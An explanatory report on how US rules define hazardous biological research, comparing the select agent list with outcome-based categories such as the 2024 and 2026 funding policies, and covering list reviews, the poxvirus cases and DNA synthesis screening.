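# Agent lists and outcome-based categories in US oversight of dual-use biology, and their use as templates for defining hazardous AI methods

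## What is the difference between listing dangerous agents and listing dangerous outcomes?

Several US federal rules single out biological research that could do great harm through a laboratory accident or misuse of the results. One way to define what a rule covers is to list organisms and toxins, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, and regulate the people who work with them. Another is to describe effects an experiment might have, such as making a virus spread more easily, and regulate work likely to have those effects, whatever the organism.

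Since 2012, officials have often used both approaches in the same policy. In July 2026, they dropped the list of organisms from the rules on federal research funding. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the change as a shift from a "list-based approach" to a risk-based one. The select agent regulations, a separate body of law on named organisms and toxins, remain in force.

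In these rules, a biological agent is a microorganism, an infectious material or a component of either that can cause disease or other harm. The rules cover toxins along with these agents.

### Dual use research

Most of the research at issue has a legitimate purpose. Biologists call it dual use because the knowledge it yields can be used to help or to harm. One example is work on H5N1 bird flu, which in the early 2000s killed an estimated 60 percent of the people known to have caught it but did not spread readily from person to person. Two projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) examined whether the virus could come to spread by the respiratory route, and they became controversial in 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes the dispute over such work. Supporters argue that it helps health officials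 decide which changes in wild viruses to watch for and which vaccines to stockpile. Critics answer that an altered virus could escape, or that the published results could help someone who wants to start a pandemic.

Almost any finding in biology could conceivably be misused, so officials reserve the term dual-use research of concern (DURC) for legitimate life-sciences research whose results someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm. Grant reviewers would struggle to apply this definition alone, because it doesn't specify how serious the harm must be or how much modification counts as "little". Agent lists and outcome categories are meant to give them more specific criteria for checking a proposal.

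### Agent list, outcome category, combined test

An agent list applies to any laboratory that has a listed organism or toxin, whether the laboratory experiments on it or only keeps it in a freezer. The main US list is that of the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together. The list includes the anthrax bacterium, the smallpox virus, foot-and-mouth disease virus and the toxin ricin.

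An outcome category, also called a function-based category, applies to research because of what it is likely to bring about. Its definition needs more parts than a list does, because it must describe the effect, specify how likely the effect must be and, usually, specify how bad the consequences would have to be. The 2026 policy covers seven effects, including greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment. The research must seek one of these effects, achieve it or run a "substantial risk" of achieving it, and must also be capable of "significant negative societal consequences".

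Category 1 of the 2024 policy used a combined test of agents and outcomes, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). A project had to involve a listed agent and either produce one of nine listed outcomes or be "reasonably anticipated" to produce one. The institution or the funder then had to judge that the work was dual-use research of concern (DURC).

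A hypothetical university laboratory works on barn fever virus, an invented livestock virus. It may want to compare two diagnostic tests for the virus, or to learn whether the virus could become more transmissible between herds. In this example, a more transmissible form would badly damage farming, so the transmissibility study meets any condition about serious consequences.

| Is the virus on the list? | Aim of the project | Agent list | Outcome category | Combined test |
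|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Compare diagnostic tests | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Yes | Study greater transmissibility | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| No | Compare diagnostic tests | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| No | Study greater transmissibility | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply |

The agent-list column is easier to fill in than the outcome column. Anyone who can identify the virus can fill it in before work starts, and an inspector can check the answer later. For the outcome column, reviewers must predict what the work will produce. The rule would still apply if the transmissibility study failed to change the virus, because reviewers judge a proposal by the results they expect.

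The Congressional Research Service points out that experiments can also raise virulence or transmissibility unintentionally. Under the 2026 policy, investigators who find that a funded project may meet the definition must therefore stop immediately and notify their institution and their funder within 24 hours.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers harmless work and under-inclusive if it misses dangerous work. In the barn fever example, an agent list can make either error. If the virus is on the list, the laboratory has to meet security rules even to compare diagnostic tests. If the virus is off the list, the transmissibility study goes ahead without review. The outcome category avoids both errors, but the example favours it by stipulating what the experiment would do. Real reviewers have to predict the outcome, and they can overestimate or underestimate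 the danger.

The combined test covers only projects that the agent list and the outcome category would each cover alone. It therefore never over-includes more than either of them, and it misses everything that either of them misses. The laboratory avoids a review of the diagnostic comparison, but the transmissibility study also goes unreviewed whenever barn fever is unlisted.

A definition's breadth matters as well as its form. In ordinary scientific use, "gain of function" means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. The Congressional Research Service warns that a ban that broad could disrupt work in health, bioenergy and environmental clean-up that raises no security concern. A narrow definition might have little effect, and researchers might interpret it to exclude their own work. The Congressional Research Service also quotes an objection specific to agent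 lists from Sam Weiss Evans and colleagues, who write that a list "assumes that we already know what to worry about".

Complaints are a poor guide to which of the two errors is more common. A scientist who has to fill in forms for harmless work notices immediately and complains, but dangerous work that no rule covers may go unnoticed unless something goes wrong.

### Laws and funding conditions

How a rule defines danger does not determine whom it binds. Congress could write an outcome category into law, and a funder can attach an agent list to a grant, as federal funders did under the 2014 DURC policy. In practice, the United States has put its main agent list into law and left its outcome categories mostly to the terms of federal grants and contracts.

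The select agent regulations apply to everyone who holds a listed agent, regardless of who pays for the work. No person or organisation may possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate of registration, apart from certain exemptions, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration and related security risk assessments*. Of the 230 organisations registered in 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counts 36 percent as academic and 17 percent as commercial. The health department's inspector general can impose civil penalties on violators.

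When a policy is a condition of federal funding, a university agrees to it by accepting a grant, but a company that takes no federal money is not bound by it. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. It is unclear how much of that work would have met the 2024 definitions. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes a gap in both what officials can see and what they can regulate. Closing the gap would take new regulations under existing statutes or new legislation, according to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). A footnote in the 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would require further legislation.

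Still, a funding condition can apply to more than the project the government funds. Under the 2026 policy, an institution that takes federal life-sciences money must check all of its life-sciences research, including privately funded work, against the definitions, and must report what it finds to its main federal funder each year. An institution that breaks the terms may lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-sciences funds for up to five years. Recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's payment decisions. This is a term from the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so a false assurance may carry legal liability as well as the loss of a grant.

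### Who applies the rules

The select agent regulations require organisations that hold a listed agent, and the individuals with access to it, to register with federal regulators. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service jointly manage the program, according to CDC's *About the Federal Select Agent Program*. They review each organisation's plans for security, safety and emergencies, and the staff undergo federal background investigations. A class of restricted experiments also needs federal review, so even under this list-based system the regulators consider more than the name of the organism.

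Under the funding policies, review starts with the scientist who wants to do the experiment. The 2026 policy has the principal investigator, who leads the project, decide whether a proposal meets the definition and attest to the answer in writing. If the proposal may meet it, the investigator and the institution's review body do an initial analysis of risks and benefits. That body must have at least five members with relevant scientific expertise. An official at the institution certifies the application. The funding agency then checks the attestation and looks for problematic work that the institution missed. If the agency is considering funding a potential case, it refers the case to a single independent review body for the whole government, which makes a recommendation.

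The weakness is that investigators make the first judgement, and they would usually prefer the answer to be no. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative attestations each year, which should deter careless or dishonest answers but will not give investigators expertise they lack.

### How the rules accumulated

Much of this system developed in response to particular events. In 1995 a microbiologist obtained plague bacteria by mail order under false pretences. Congress responded with a 1996 law on transfers of dangerous agents, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* recounts. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, Congress extended the controls to possession and use in 2002. The Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005) dates the health department's first interim rule on possession, use and transfer to December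 13, 2002.

Outcome categories came from scientists' advice to government. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces them to a 2004 National Research Council report that recommended reviewing certain "experiments of concern". A federal advisory committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, then helped establish the DURC label, and the funding policies followed.

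The 2024 policy no longer applies. Gillum and colleagues write that Executive Order 14292 "rescinded" it in May 2025, though they also describe the order as a call to revise or replace it. The policy of July 20, 2026 formally replaced the 2024 policy and left the select agent regulations unchanged. Work that NIH paused under the 2025 order as potentially dangerous stays on hold until the agency sets its own requirements under the new policy, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

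| Year | Rule or report | Form of definition | Force and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996/97 | Section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act; transfer rule effective April 15, 1997 | Agent list | Law on transfers; later regulations took its place |
| 2002 | Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, including its agricultural part | Agent list | Law; the select agent regulations under it remain in force |
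| 2004 | National Research Council, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* | Outcome categories: seven experiments of concern | Advice |
| 2007 | National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, proposed framework for overseeing dual-use research | Outcome categories | Advice |
| 2012 | Policy for federal oversight of DURC | Combined test | Instructions to funding agencies; no longer in force |
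| 2014 | Policy for institutional oversight of DURC | Combined test, with 15 agents and toxins | Funding condition; no longer in force |
| 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight | Outcome category | Guidance to funding agencies; no longer in force |
| 2024 | Policy on DURC and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Combined test in Category 1; outcome category in Category 2 | Funding condition, due to start May 6, 2025; replaced in 2026 |
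| 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Outcome category | Suspension of federal funding; in force until agencies put the 2026 policy into practice |
| 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Outcome category, for any biological agent | Funding condition; current policy |

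## How does the select agent list work, and how does an agent get on or off it?

The 1996 law required a laboratory to register if it shipped or received a listed agent, but not if it only possessed one. In 2002, Congress extended the controls to possession and use, and divided responsibility for the list between two departments. The health secretary must list agents and toxins with the "potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety". The agriculture secretary must list those that could severely threaten animals, plants or the products made from them.

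### The criteria for listing

Congress gave each secretary criteria to consider instead of defining "severe". The health criteria appear in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), and the agriculture department published its own in a companion Federal Register rule the same day.

| Consideration | Health list | Agriculture list |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Effect of exposure on human health | Effect of exposure on animal or plant health, and on the production and sale of animal or plant products |
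| Spread | How contagious the agent is and how it reaches people | How readily the agent causes disease, or how toxic the toxin is, and how it reaches animals or plants |
| Countermeasures | Whether drugs and immunisations exist and work | Whether drugs and preventive treatments exist and work |
| Effect on research | No separate criterion | Whether listing would do substantial harm to research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off |
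| Anything else | Other criteria the secretary considers appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people | Other criteria the secretary considers appropriate |

Congress added the research criterion in the 2018 Farm Bill. The last row allows, but does not require, the health secretary to consider harm to research.

For its latest review, CDC divided the health criteria into 15 factors, including death rate, stability in air, ease of production and ease of genetic alteration. The statute sets no weights or passing score, so two expert panels could disagree about a borderline agent based on the same evidence.

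Nearly all of these factors describe what an agent can do, so officials who write an agent list have to judge effects, much as reviewers do under an outcome category. But officials judge each agent once, mostly as it occurs in nature, and a laboratory then only has to check whether its agent is on the list.

### The biennial review

Both departments must review and republish their lists at least every two years, but a review can take much longer. The latest one began in March 2020, when the departments asked the public which agents they should drop. A committee of federal experts met seven times between June and December that year to go through the comments. The departments proposed their changes in January 2024 and published final rules that December. The rules took effect on January 16, 2025. The agriculture department says this review began within two years of the end of the previous one,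 which suggests that it reads the deadline as a limit on when the next review must start.

The delay mattered most for three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause a livestock disease people can also catch. Of the 335 comments CDC received in 2020, 325 supported removing at least one of the three, and two favoured keeping them. Laboratories still had to treat all three as select agents for almost five more years.

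CDC removed them because the disease rarely kills people, rarely spreads from person to person, and can be treated with antibiotics. These reasons closely follow the statutory criteria. The agriculture department added that modern cattle farming limits the spread of *Brucella abortus* between animals and that an effective vaccine exists. It also agreed with commenters that the rules burdened research.

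African horse sickness virus was a harder case, because it often kills the horses it infects. One commenter objected to its removal because the insects that carry the virus live in the United States and no vaccine is available there. The agriculture department accepted both points but still removed the virus. In its view, the law is about whether a pathogen is deadly and also "whether it is likely to be used as a bioterrorism agent". An attacker would need the virus and the insects in the same place, and vaccines exist in other countries. The fifth removal was *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*, a plant pathogen that survives and reproduces only in its host plant and would be difficult to produce and spread in quantity.

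The reply about horse sickness shows that officials judge an agent by how useful it would be to an attacker. That overlaps with how much damage a laboratory accident could do and how dangerous the agent might become after an experiment, but the three can differ.

The review added no agents, though CDC considered adding four hantaviruses, a family of viruses carried by rodents. In 2012, the departments removed 19 agents and added three, including the virus that causes SARS.

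### Three groups and a top tier

The list has three parts. The health department alone regulates agents and toxins that threaten people, and the agriculture department alone regulates those that threaten animals or plants. The two departments jointly regulate "overlap" agents, such as the anthrax bacterium, which threaten both people and animals. The health regulations are in part 73 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the animal regulations are in part 121 of title 9, and the plant regulations are in part 331 of title 7. Overlap agents appear in both the health and animal regulations.

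The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 shows 68 entries at the end of that year. The five removals leave 63, of which 36 are on the health list, 8 are overlap agents and 19 are on the agriculture list. The health list still had 36 entries in February 2026, according to a copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a private website.

Since 2012 the departments have also marked some entries as Tier 1. The agriculture department said in the Federal Register that ranking agents by their potential for misuse would let regulators focus security on the highest-ranked ones. Officials looked for agents that could cause mass casualties or devastate the economy, that spread between hosts, that infect at a low dose, or that had attracted interest as weapons. Tier 1 now has 15 entries, including the anthrax and plague bacteria, the smallpox viruses and foot-and-mouth disease virus. In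 2024, 119 of the 230 registered organisations held at least one Tier 1 agent.

An agent can move between tiers without leaving the list. In the latest review, CDC raised Nipah virus to Tier 1 because it can pass between people, kills a high proportion of those it infects and leaves survivors with severe long-term effects. CDC also proposed removing the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin from Tier 1 but dropped the proposal after public comments, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024).

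### What a laboratory must do once an agent is listed

A laboratory must register before it can obtain a select agent. It submits a form naming the agent, the people who will have access, the location and the planned work. Regulators inspect the site before issuing a certificate, which typically lasts three years. The process can take years. Of the 15 new applications under review in 2024, 12 were from earlier years, including two from 2019.

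The laboratory must also ask for approval when its plans change. Regulators approved 960 amendments in 2024, 551 of which modified an existing description of the work. So although the rules apply to a laboratory because its agent is named on the list, regulators also learn a good deal about what it does with the agent.

Everyone with access to select agents must pass a security risk assessment, in which an FBI unit checks electronic records for anything that bars the person under federal law, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or being in the country illegally. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The FBI identified 18 people that year as barred, four of whom appealed without success. A records check reveals little about the intentions of someone with a clean record. Tier 1 therefore brought stricter background checks and periodic monitoring, as Luiggi reported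 in *Newly blacklisted pathogens*.

A laboratory needs prior approval to send a select agent to anyone, and the recipient must be registered. Regulators approved 231 transfers in 2024. Laboratories must also report any theft, loss or release immediately. A "release" includes exposing a worker, for example through a needle stick or an animal bite, as well as an escape from the building. Regulators received 273 reports of releases in 2024, none of which led to illness. They also received nine reports of losses, most of which turned out to be record-keeping errors, and no reports of theft.

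Regulators enforce these rules through inspections, which may be unannounced. They made 196 in 2024. They can suspend or revoke a registration, refer a case for civil fines or notify the FBI of a possible crime. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2024 that no other general federal oversight of laboratory safety and security carried enforceable legal penalties.

Regulators seldom use the heaviest penalties. In 2024 they did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and they referred one organisation for possible fines. Gregory Demske, chief counsel to the health department's inspector general, testified in July 2015 that his office had found 30 violations in 13 years and collected about $2.4 million. These figures alone don't show whether penalties are rare because most laboratories comply or because inspectors prefer to help them correct their mistakes.

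### Where the list already looks at function

The select agent rules depart from a pure agent list in several places, each of which involves some judgement about what the material can do.

A laboratory can ask regulators to exclude a weakened strain of a listed organism, or a less poisonous version of a listed toxin, from the rules. If they agree, they publish the decision so that others can use the same material without registering. This reduces over-inclusion, since a vaccine strain and a deadly strain may share a species name. The agriculture department received only one new request in 2024, for a weakened African swine fever virus, and refused it.

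Regulators also exempt toxin holdings below a set weight, because toxins do not reproduce. In the latest review, CDC raised this limit for one group of conotoxins, poisons made by cone snails, from 100 to 200 milligrams.

The rules on "restricted experiments" add scrutiny where most of the exclusions remove it. Even a registered laboratory needs specific approval before it may do one of these experiments or keep what the experiment produces. There are three types:

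- giving a select agent resistance to a drug, when the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control;
- making genetic material that encodes an exceptionally lethal select toxin, a description that currently fits only botulinum toxin;
- creating hybrids of the SARS virus and the virus that causes Covid-19 by transferring virulence factors, the components that help a virus cause disease, from either one to the other.

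The drug-resistance rule is a narrow, combined test. A registered laboratory that wanted to make a select agent more transmissible would have to describe the work to regulators, but the project would count as a restricted experiment only if it also fell into one of the three types. Very few projects do, and in 2024 regulators received two requests, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved both.

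The coronavirus hybrids are also on the list itself, through an entry added in 2021. The SARS virus was already a select agent, but the Covid-19 virus is not, so a hospital laboratory can handle it without registering. Under the 2021 entry, a Covid-19 virus becomes a select agent if someone deliberately gives it genetic material for the SARS virus's virulence factors.

This entry is unusual because it defines a virus by its history (someone altered it deliberately) and by the function of what they transferred. To apply it, a laboratory has to know which components of the SARS virus count as virulence factors, which is a scientific question. The entry is still not an outcome category, because it applies whether or not the hybrid is more dangerous than its parents. Regulators can therefore use it to cover a virus that does not exist in nature without anyone having to predict how that virus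 will behave.

### What the list costs research

Scientists have long complained that the rules slow down useful work. The main attempt to measure the effect is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and colleagues, 2010). The PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, introduced the grounds for barring people from select agents. Dias and colleagues compared the scientific literature on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after the two laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list, as a control. They counted papers, authors, new authors and collaborations between institutions, and compared the number of papers with the amount of US research funding.

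After 2002, more people published on Ebola and anthrax, more organisations took part, and the work did not become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. Authors also left the field and were replaced faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

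The most striking result concerned money. Each paper took roughly two to five times as much research funding as it had before the laws.

The study cannot establish that regulation caused the fall in papers per dollar. Federal spending on biodefence rose steeply after the anthrax letters of 2001, at about the same time as the new rules took effect. A sudden increase in funding can itself lower the number of papers per dollar, because some of the money goes into buildings and training, and papers appear years after the grants. *Klebsiella* was not a bioterrorism priority, so it is a weak control for that increase. Two pathogens may not represent the whole list, and publication counts leave out both the studies that scientists decided not to attempt and any attacks or accidents that the rules prevented. I would not rely much on the two-to-five figure. The finding that the field grew under the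 rules looks more reliable, though the new funding probably explains much of that growth too.

The agriculture department's 2024 rule describes how listing *Brucella* hindered research. Few couriers would carry it under the transfer rules, so shipping became too expensive for many laboratories, and they shared fewer samples. The regulations also effectively prevented trials that mix vaccinated animals with naturally infected ones, which would show whether a vaccine works in a herd. When it announced the removals, the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) acknowledged that the regulations "limit the amount and types of research" into countermeasures.

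The department also reports that more research and better public information followed after the agents that cause Valley fever, a fungal disease, left the list in 2012. It gives no publication counts to support this, and it was arguing for removing more agents at the time. Still, its account is more credible than the same complaint from a laboratory, because regulators are describing the drawbacks of their own rules.

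Agents remain subject to other controls after delisting. CDC still recommends high-containment laboratories for work with *Brucella*, farmers and vets must still report outbreaks in livestock, and moving the bacteria requires a permit that costs $150.

The Federal Select Agent Program reports that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died, and no member of the public has fallen ill, from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory. Nobody knows how many deaths or illnesses, if any, the rules prevented.

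### Knowing in advance whether the rules apply

The list's main merit is that a laboratory can find out in advance whether it is covered. In May 2026, Kansas State University's *Support research safety* (2026) asked researchers to check their inventories and notify the university by July 1 if they were using any listed toxin. A laboratory manager can do this with a stock list, and an inspector should get the same answer, so a penalty for getting it wrong is easier to justify. Later funding policies reused names from the list partly because of this clarity.

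The names on the list need updating because biologists reclassify organisms. In the latest review, CDC changed "Ebola virus" to the genus *Ebolavirus* for this reason and added a note directing readers to the program's website for current names.

A larger difficulty is that laboratories do not always know what they have. Shortly before the possession rules came out, some safety experts expected them to affect 200 to 250 laboratories, but the committee drafting the rules counted 1,653 with listed agents or toxins, according to The Scientist's *Sweeping controls on select agents*. A commercial summary of a CDC notice, *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, refers to at least 100 discoveries of select agents or toxins at unregistered facilities since 2003.

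Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories test samples to find out what is in them, so their staff may handle a select agent without the right protection before anyone identifies it. A facility that identifies one must notify regulators and then register, destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory. Unregistered laboratories submitted 190 of the 273 release reports in 2024, and they accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment afterwards.

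## What do agent lists miss, and can function be read from a gene sequence instead?

Two poxvirus experiments, one on mousepox and one on horsepox, are common examples of what an agent list can miss. Both viruses belong to the same family as smallpox, but neither was a select agent.

### Mousepox and horsepox

Mice are a serious farm pest in Australia, and scientists there were trying to develop a virus that would make the animals infertile. In 2001, they reported that their altered mousepox virus instead killed mice, including some vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not infect people, but the result raised the fear that someone could alter a human poxvirus so that vaccines no longer worked well against it.

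In 2017, news broke that a Canadian team had synthesised horsepox, a virus believed to be extinct in nature, without a natural sample. The team hoped to develop a vaccine, and few experts thought horsepox itself posed much danger to people. Critics worried that someone might be able to make smallpox the same way. Smallpox no longer circulates, and only two laboratories officially hold it.

| Rule | Mousepox, reported in 2001 | Horsepox, reported in 2017 |
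|---|---|---|
| US select agent regulations | Did not apply: unlisted virus, foreign laboratory | Did not apply: unlisted virus, foreign laboratory |
| US DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 | Did not yet exist | Did not apply: horsepox was not among the 15 listed agents and toxins |
| US smallpox statute of 2004 | Did not yet exist | Did not apply, on the Justice Department's reading that it covers only viruses that cause smallpox |
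| Biological Weapons Convention | Applied, but allows peaceful research | Applied, but allows peaceful research |
| National biosafety rules | Applied, mainly to prevent accidents | Applied, mainly to prevent accidents |

The horsepox case shows how a test that requires both a listed agent and an outcome of concern can fail. The DURC policies treated the re-creation of an extinct agent as an outcome of concern, but only for agents on their list. They did not cover the re-creation of horsepox because it was not listed.

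The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty against germ warfare, bans holding biological agents that have no peaceful justification. It doesn't use outcome categories, and it has never had a list of agents, as the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) notes. A test of purpose applies to any organism, but it gives officials no reason to review a scientist whose purpose is peaceful, as it was in both of these experiments.

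An outcome category for vaccine resistance would describe the mousepox result well, but reviewers would have had to predict that result before the experiment. The scientists presented it as a surprise, though two other Australian researchers, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, replied the same year that the team could have predicted it. If specialists disagree about whether a result was predictable even after seeing it, a reviewer who has only the proposal could easily miss it. Reviewers would not have needed to predict the horsepox result, because the team set out to make the virus.

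### The argument over lists

*Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006), a report by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, made the broadest official criticism of lists. It states that "lists are inherently problematic" and advises officials to consider the properties that make pathogens and toxins dangerous, and how new technology could change those properties.

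The committee's main reason was that biology was advancing quickly. It expected any list of future threats drawn up in 2006 to stay useful for months rather than years. It also thought the select agent list was too narrow, because it left out organisms that nobody had made yet and many biologically active compounds, including some that act on the body's regulatory systems. It warned that a list can create "an unwarranted sense of security because of what is not on it".

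The committee accepted that anyone who sets priorities ends up making a list, and it suggested a separate list for each purpose, such as funding research, watching for outbreaks and guiding intelligence work. It also expected smallpox and most other listed agents to remain dangerous.

This advice is more useful to people who assess threats than to people who must obey a rule. An intelligence analyst can keep an open-ended account of what might become dangerous, but a laboratory manager, who could face up to ten years in prison for breaking the select agent rules, needs to know whether the rules cover a particular vial. Defenders of lists therefore reply that the list is the only part of the system a laboratory can apply without judgement.

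The National Research Council committee of 2010 took a similar view. It called a list of named agents "a reasonable model" and said the regulations were right to focus on agents that experience has shown to be dangerous. It described their purpose as keeping those agents away from would-be attackers, mainly by tracking known stocks between registered holders. If a new agent proves dangerous, officials can add it to the list.

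Waiting to list a new pathogen can also help. Officials left the SARS virus off the list in early 2004, partly because security rules might have slowed research into a new disease. The committee credited international collaboration with containing the epidemic.

Applying a list still takes some judgement. The National Research Council committee gave the example of a SARS researcher with scores of related strains, none identical to the original virus. One small genetic difference can make a strain harmless, while many differences elsewhere may have no effect. The regulations named no reference sequence for comparison, so if officials listed SARS, the researcher would have to decide which strains to register. Registering too many would waste time and money, and registering too few could lead to prosecution.

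### Early attempts to add function to the list

Regulators tried to cover altered organisms from the start. The 1996 rule included modified microorganisms and genetic material from listed agents if they had been "shown to produce or encode for a factor associated with a disease". This made function part of the definition, but only if someone had already demonstrated it. The rule did not require anyone to predict what a new sequence would do, and it did not cover unlisted organisms.

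Congress tried a numerical approach in the 2004 smallpox statute, which makes it a crime to make or possess the smallpox virus without authority from the health secretary. The definition includes material that shares at least 85 percent of the virus's gene sequence. The National Research Council committee pointed out that this could mean two different things:

- a fragment that makes up at least 85 percent of the smallpox genome;
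- a complete genome that is at least 85 percent identical to that of smallpox.

On the latter reading, the statute might have made it a crime to work with the smallpox vaccine virus, a close relative of the smallpox virus. Congress surely did not intend that. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended repealing the statute in 2006. In 2008 the Justice Department said it covered only viruses that cause smallpox.

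The Justice Department's reading protected vaccine research, but it also replaced a test of similarity to the smallpox virus with a test of function. A DNA supplier can measure how similar a sequence is, but can't easily tell whether an unfamiliar one would cause smallpox.

### Why the 2010 committee said no

In 2006 the advisory board also proposed studying a more ambitious change, replacing the list with a system based on features predicted from an organism's genetic sequence, such as its ability to cause disease. NIH then asked the National Research Council what scientific advances this would require.

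If software could identify dangerous gene sequences, regulators would have a definition based on outcomes that was as easy to apply as a list.

The National Research Council committee concluded that this was impossible at the time and would remain so for the foreseeable future. One reason was that select agent status depends partly on facts outside the organism, including public fear, economic damage and the availability of treatments. For example, African horse sickness virus was later removed from the list partly because an attacker would also need the insects that carry it, a fact that can't be learned from the virus's genome.

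The biology was a larger obstacle. According to the National Research Council, scientists would find it easiest to predict the function of a single protein, the molecule a gene typically encodes. A group of proteins that work together would be harder, and a whole organism in a controlled environment harder still. Predicting disease is hardest, because it requires understanding the pathogen, its host and their surroundings at the same time. The committee thought scientists would probably have cured the common cold by the time they could do this.

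There is also no natural point at which an organism becomes dangerous enough to regulate. One microbe may kill many of the people it infects but spread poorly, while another spreads easily but causes only mild illness. Even if officials could predict both properties perfectly, they would still have to decide which organisms to regulate.

The committee also thought that a criminal law needs a higher standard of accuracy than a warning does. A forecast that is usually right can help a supplier decide which customers to call, but it would be a poor basis for sending someone to prison. The committee wrote that the only reliable way to predict how dangerous an agent is was actual experience with it, and that a workable predictive system might be decades or more than a century away.

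The National Research Council committee did not want the government to speed up work on predicting function from gene sequences for the sake of regulation. Prediction and design depend on the same knowledge, so a tool that could recognise a dangerous genome might also help someone design one. The committee expected a research programme devoted solely to predicting select agent properties to have "only negative consequences", and it advised officials to watch general progress in biology instead.

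### Classification and yellow flags

The committee did think that software could sort sequences into known families, which is simpler than predicting function. This idea led to two proposals.

The first was a classification system to define which sequences each name on the select agent list covers. Suppose barn fever, the invented livestock virus, is on the list, and a supplier receives an order for part of its genome with a few changes. The system would need one rule for how much of the genome must be present and another for how closely each part must match known strains. With both rules fixed, two suppliers given the same order should agree on whether it legally counts as barn fever, but they still wouldn't know whether the DNA could produce a working virus.

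One objection is that wrongdoers can use a precise boundary to work out how to stay outside it. The National Research Council committee replied that the regulations can only make dangerous agents harder to get, since many exist in nature. It also proposed a looser "yellow flag" system for suspicious material outside the boundary.

Under that proposal, scientists would maintain a central database of sequences and record the evidence about what each one does. A sequence might be flagged, for instance, because a researcher had found that it made a pathogen more harmful. A supplier that matched an order to a flagged sequence would contact the customer, make sure the customer was legitimate and ask for any evidence about the risk. Expert groups would review the evidence and could remove the flag or suggest the agent for the select agent list. The flag would not restrict access to the sequence.

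Probably neither system would have stopped the two poxvirus experiments. The committee wanted the legal boundaries to exclude existing organisms that were not select agents, which would have left out both viruses. The mousepox paper might have led to a yellow flag, but only after the experiment was over. If an order for horsepox DNA had been flagged, the supplier would have checked the customer and found a university laboratory with a legitimate purpose.

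The committee offered both systems as proposals but did not recommend either, because it had not studied their costs. It did recommend that officials define each name on the list clearly enough for a DNA supplier to tell from a sequence whether the select agent rules apply.

### From listed organisms to sequences of concern

DNA suppliers make genetic material from sequences that customers send them, so they need a definition that works on a sequence alone. In 2009 the health department drafted voluntary guidance asking suppliers to follow up on orders longer than 200 base pairs, the paired units of DNA, if the sequence was unique to a select agent. The department acknowledged that other sequences could be dangerous, but it didn't list them because any list would be incomplete. It still encouraged suppliers to investigate such sequences, though the National Research Council committee doubted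 that companies would know how.

The government later tried to fill this gap with the term "sequences of concern". According to a notice in the Federal Register (2023), officials revised the earlier guidance partly because some sequences may contribute to disease or other harm when moved into a new genetic setting. This shifts attention from a sequence's source organism to what the sequence might do.

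In April 2024, the White House announced that researchers with federal life-sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from suppliers that followed its screening framework. The May 2025 executive order directed agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

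The replacement was late. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote that the screening standard would shift "from resemblance to function" on October 13, 2026. Suppliers would then have to catch sequences that were dangerous because of what they do, even if they did not resemble anything on a government list. The government had promised that, before the deadline, it would issue guidance on how to do this, but with eleven days left it had not issued any.

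The White House replaced the framework on November 5, 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the new policy. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding must buy only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. Suppliers must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

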